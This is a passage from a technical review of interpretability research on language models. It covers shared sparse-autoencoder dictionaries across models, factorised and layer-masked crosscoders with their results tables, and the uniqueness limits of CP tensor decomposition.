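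Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement comes directly from the training, because the loss rewards models for selecting the same features at compatible strengths. In a stricter test, they trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's reconstructions explained 97 to 98% as much variance as those of its own separate SAE, and its agreement with the others was about as high as under joint training. Its encoder still learned to select the features that the first three models had chosen, but the dictionary could not adapt to the fourth model.

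*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes a universal adapter that puts the shared part before the SAE. Each model has a linear map into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and another map back. Small networks shared by all the models complete the conversion. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models and pulls together their representations of the same text. The researchers built the space from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, then froze it and added OLMo 2 by training only OLMo 2's maps.

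A single SAE trained on this space had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. When two models processed the same text, the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either was 0.59 to 0.61, which means they shared about 24 of the 32. Pairs that included OLMo had as much overlap as the others, even though the SAE had never trained on OLMo's activations.

Kim and colleagues compare this with an overlap of about 0.001 for random sets of features, which is a very easy baseline to beat. In the common space, representations of the same text from different models are already so close that the nearest match was correct at least 99.6% of the time for held-out texts similar to the training data. Any reasonably stable SAE would therefore give them similar codes. The overlap between different texts about the same subject would be a more informative baseline.

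The researchers also screened the models before training by testing whether a linear map could align each candidate with Llama. Candidates scored either above 90% or below 5%, and only the high-scoring group went into the main study. The result therefore concerns models whose activations were already known to be compatible.

Agreement between models can't show that either dictionary has found the right features, because applying the same T to all the models leaves their strengths just as similar. In the two-feature stack, for example, treating each input as its own feature gives strengths of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models. The models then agree perfectly, even though the second feature has the wrong strengths. High agreement is good evidence that the models share a space of strengths and that their encoders divide it in the same way. To find out whether another training run would divide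 it differently, researchers would have to compare features between runs. Ognev and colleagues trained with three seeds and found that the variance explained differed by at most 0.003 for each model, but they didn't report whether the runs learned the same features.

### Factorising a crosscoder's weights

*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, May 2026) combines crosscoders with tensor decomposition to study features that extend over several layers of one model. Each crosscoder reads eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B or Gemma 2 2B, so it compares layers rather than models. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 64 on average are active per token.

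They first measured how many layers a typical feature depends on, in two ways. The older measure is the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder directions over the eight layers, divided by the largest length. It is 1 if a single layer has all the weight and 8 if every layer has the same weight. The new measure, functional coherence, uses the encoder. They set one layer's activations to zero, recorded the relative change in the feature's strength, and repeated this for every layer. They then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest change.

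Standard crosscoders scored above 7 on the first measure but only about 2 on the second. The features appeared to extend across nearly all layers, but their strengths depended on about two layers.

The loss does nothing to prevent this. Suppose two layers have identical activations x. An encoder that reads layer 1 with weights e and ignores layer 2 computes the same strength as one that reads each layer with weights e/2:

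eᵀx = (e/2)ᵀx + (e/2)ᵀx.

Both encoders have the same loss. In either case, the decoder needs a direction for each layer because it has to reconstruct both layers. These directions can therefore have equal lengths even if the encoder reads only one layer. Neighbouring layers of a transformer are similar enough, though not identical, to cause a milder form of the same problem.

Demou and colleagues made two changes. First, they treated the weights as a three-way array with neurons, features and layers as its modes, and required it to have a low-rank form. Their main version uses a tensor ring, in which each entry comes from multiplying three small matrices, one for the neuron, one for the feature and one for the layer. Another version uses CP, so the decoder weight for neuron j, feature i and layer ℓ is

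D_jiℓ = Σ_r W_jr U_ir V_ℓr.

The encoder has its own factors of the same form. Training also randomly sets whole layers of the input to zero, each with a probability of 5%, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that relies on a single layer is therefore sometimes missing when it is needed for the reconstruction.

The factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2 on Pythia-410M, but adding the masking roughly doubled it. Some improvement was likely, because the measure and the training use almost the same operation, setting layers to zero. The measure also can't distinguish a feature that several layers build jointly from one that the encoder could read equally well from any of them, because removing each layer may cause a similar change in both cases.

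The researchers also tested how well the best single feature could classify texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment. The table gives the tensor-ring version's average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, over six tasks.

| Model | SAE on one layer | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
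| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation produced the whole gain in classification, and masking reversed part of it. So the features that depended on more layers weren't the best classifiers, though they may have been easier to interpret. For Gemma, a language model judged that 3,319 features of the masked version represented a meaningful concept, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. Features that depended on many layers included one for US states and cities, while those that depended on one layer often responded to digits or punctuation. The factorised versions reduced the reconstruction error by 25 to 50%. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, so the study doesn't show whether another run would find the same features.

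Kruskal's theorem can't fill this gap, even for the CP version. The method factorises the weights that a crosscoder has learned across layers, rather than activations across models. Each feature i is a row of U that combines all R components in its own proportions, so the components r are not themselves the features. A unique decomposition would identify the components of one trained set of weights, but training again might produce different weights.

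The low-rank form doesn't restrict how features mix. Replacing the dictionary's features with invertible mixtures of them changes the decoder only in its feature mode, where some matrix M turns U into MU. W and V stay the same, and the sum still has R terms, so the mixed dictionary satisfies the low-rank requirement exactly as well as the original. Only sparsity and the details of training can favor one over the other. The same argument applies to the tensor ring.

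As it happens, the CP factors don't meet the uniqueness conditions either. With eight layers and n neurons, Kruskal's condition allows at most n + 6 components, and the generic limit is 7(n − 1). Demou and colleagues chose R to give the factorised and standard crosscoders the same number of parameters, which puts it just above the generic limit for all four models:

| Model | Neurons | Components used | Kruskal's limit | Generic limit |
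|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5,866 | 774 | 5,369 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 7,707 | 1,030 | 7,161 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 14,557 | 2,054 | 14,329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,153 | 2,310 | 16,121 |

They also trained smaller versions for Pythia-410M. The version with 3,853 components is below the generic limit, so its components could be unique, but its features would still be mixtures of those components.

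### No direct test of uniqueness

A literature search found no study that fits CP to the activations of aligned checkpoints or separately trained models and tests whether the components are unique. The closest precedent is Williams and colleagues' analysis of a small recurrent network during learning, described in the previous section. Borsoi and colleagues write that the uniqueness of CP has direct implications for interpreting neural networks, but their review is about theory.

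In their survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues rank interpretability among the least developed uses. They discuss three substantial examples, none of which decomposes activations stacked across models. One removes a nonlinear function from a type of network layer so that a three-way array of weights describes the layer exactly. Another adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder so it can distinguish a compound concept from its parts occurring together. The third writes an entire transformer as one large array that depends on the input.

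Public checkpoints would make such a test possible. For a layer with 2,048 neurons and 16,384 features, the size of Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia dictionary, the generic limit requires ten checkpoints, because the limit for nine is eight features too low. The feature weights would also have to vary in ten independent ways. A first experiment could avoid superposition by looking only for a few dominant components, fewer than the number of neurons. Two checkpoints would then be enough in principle, and more could test whether the same components fit.
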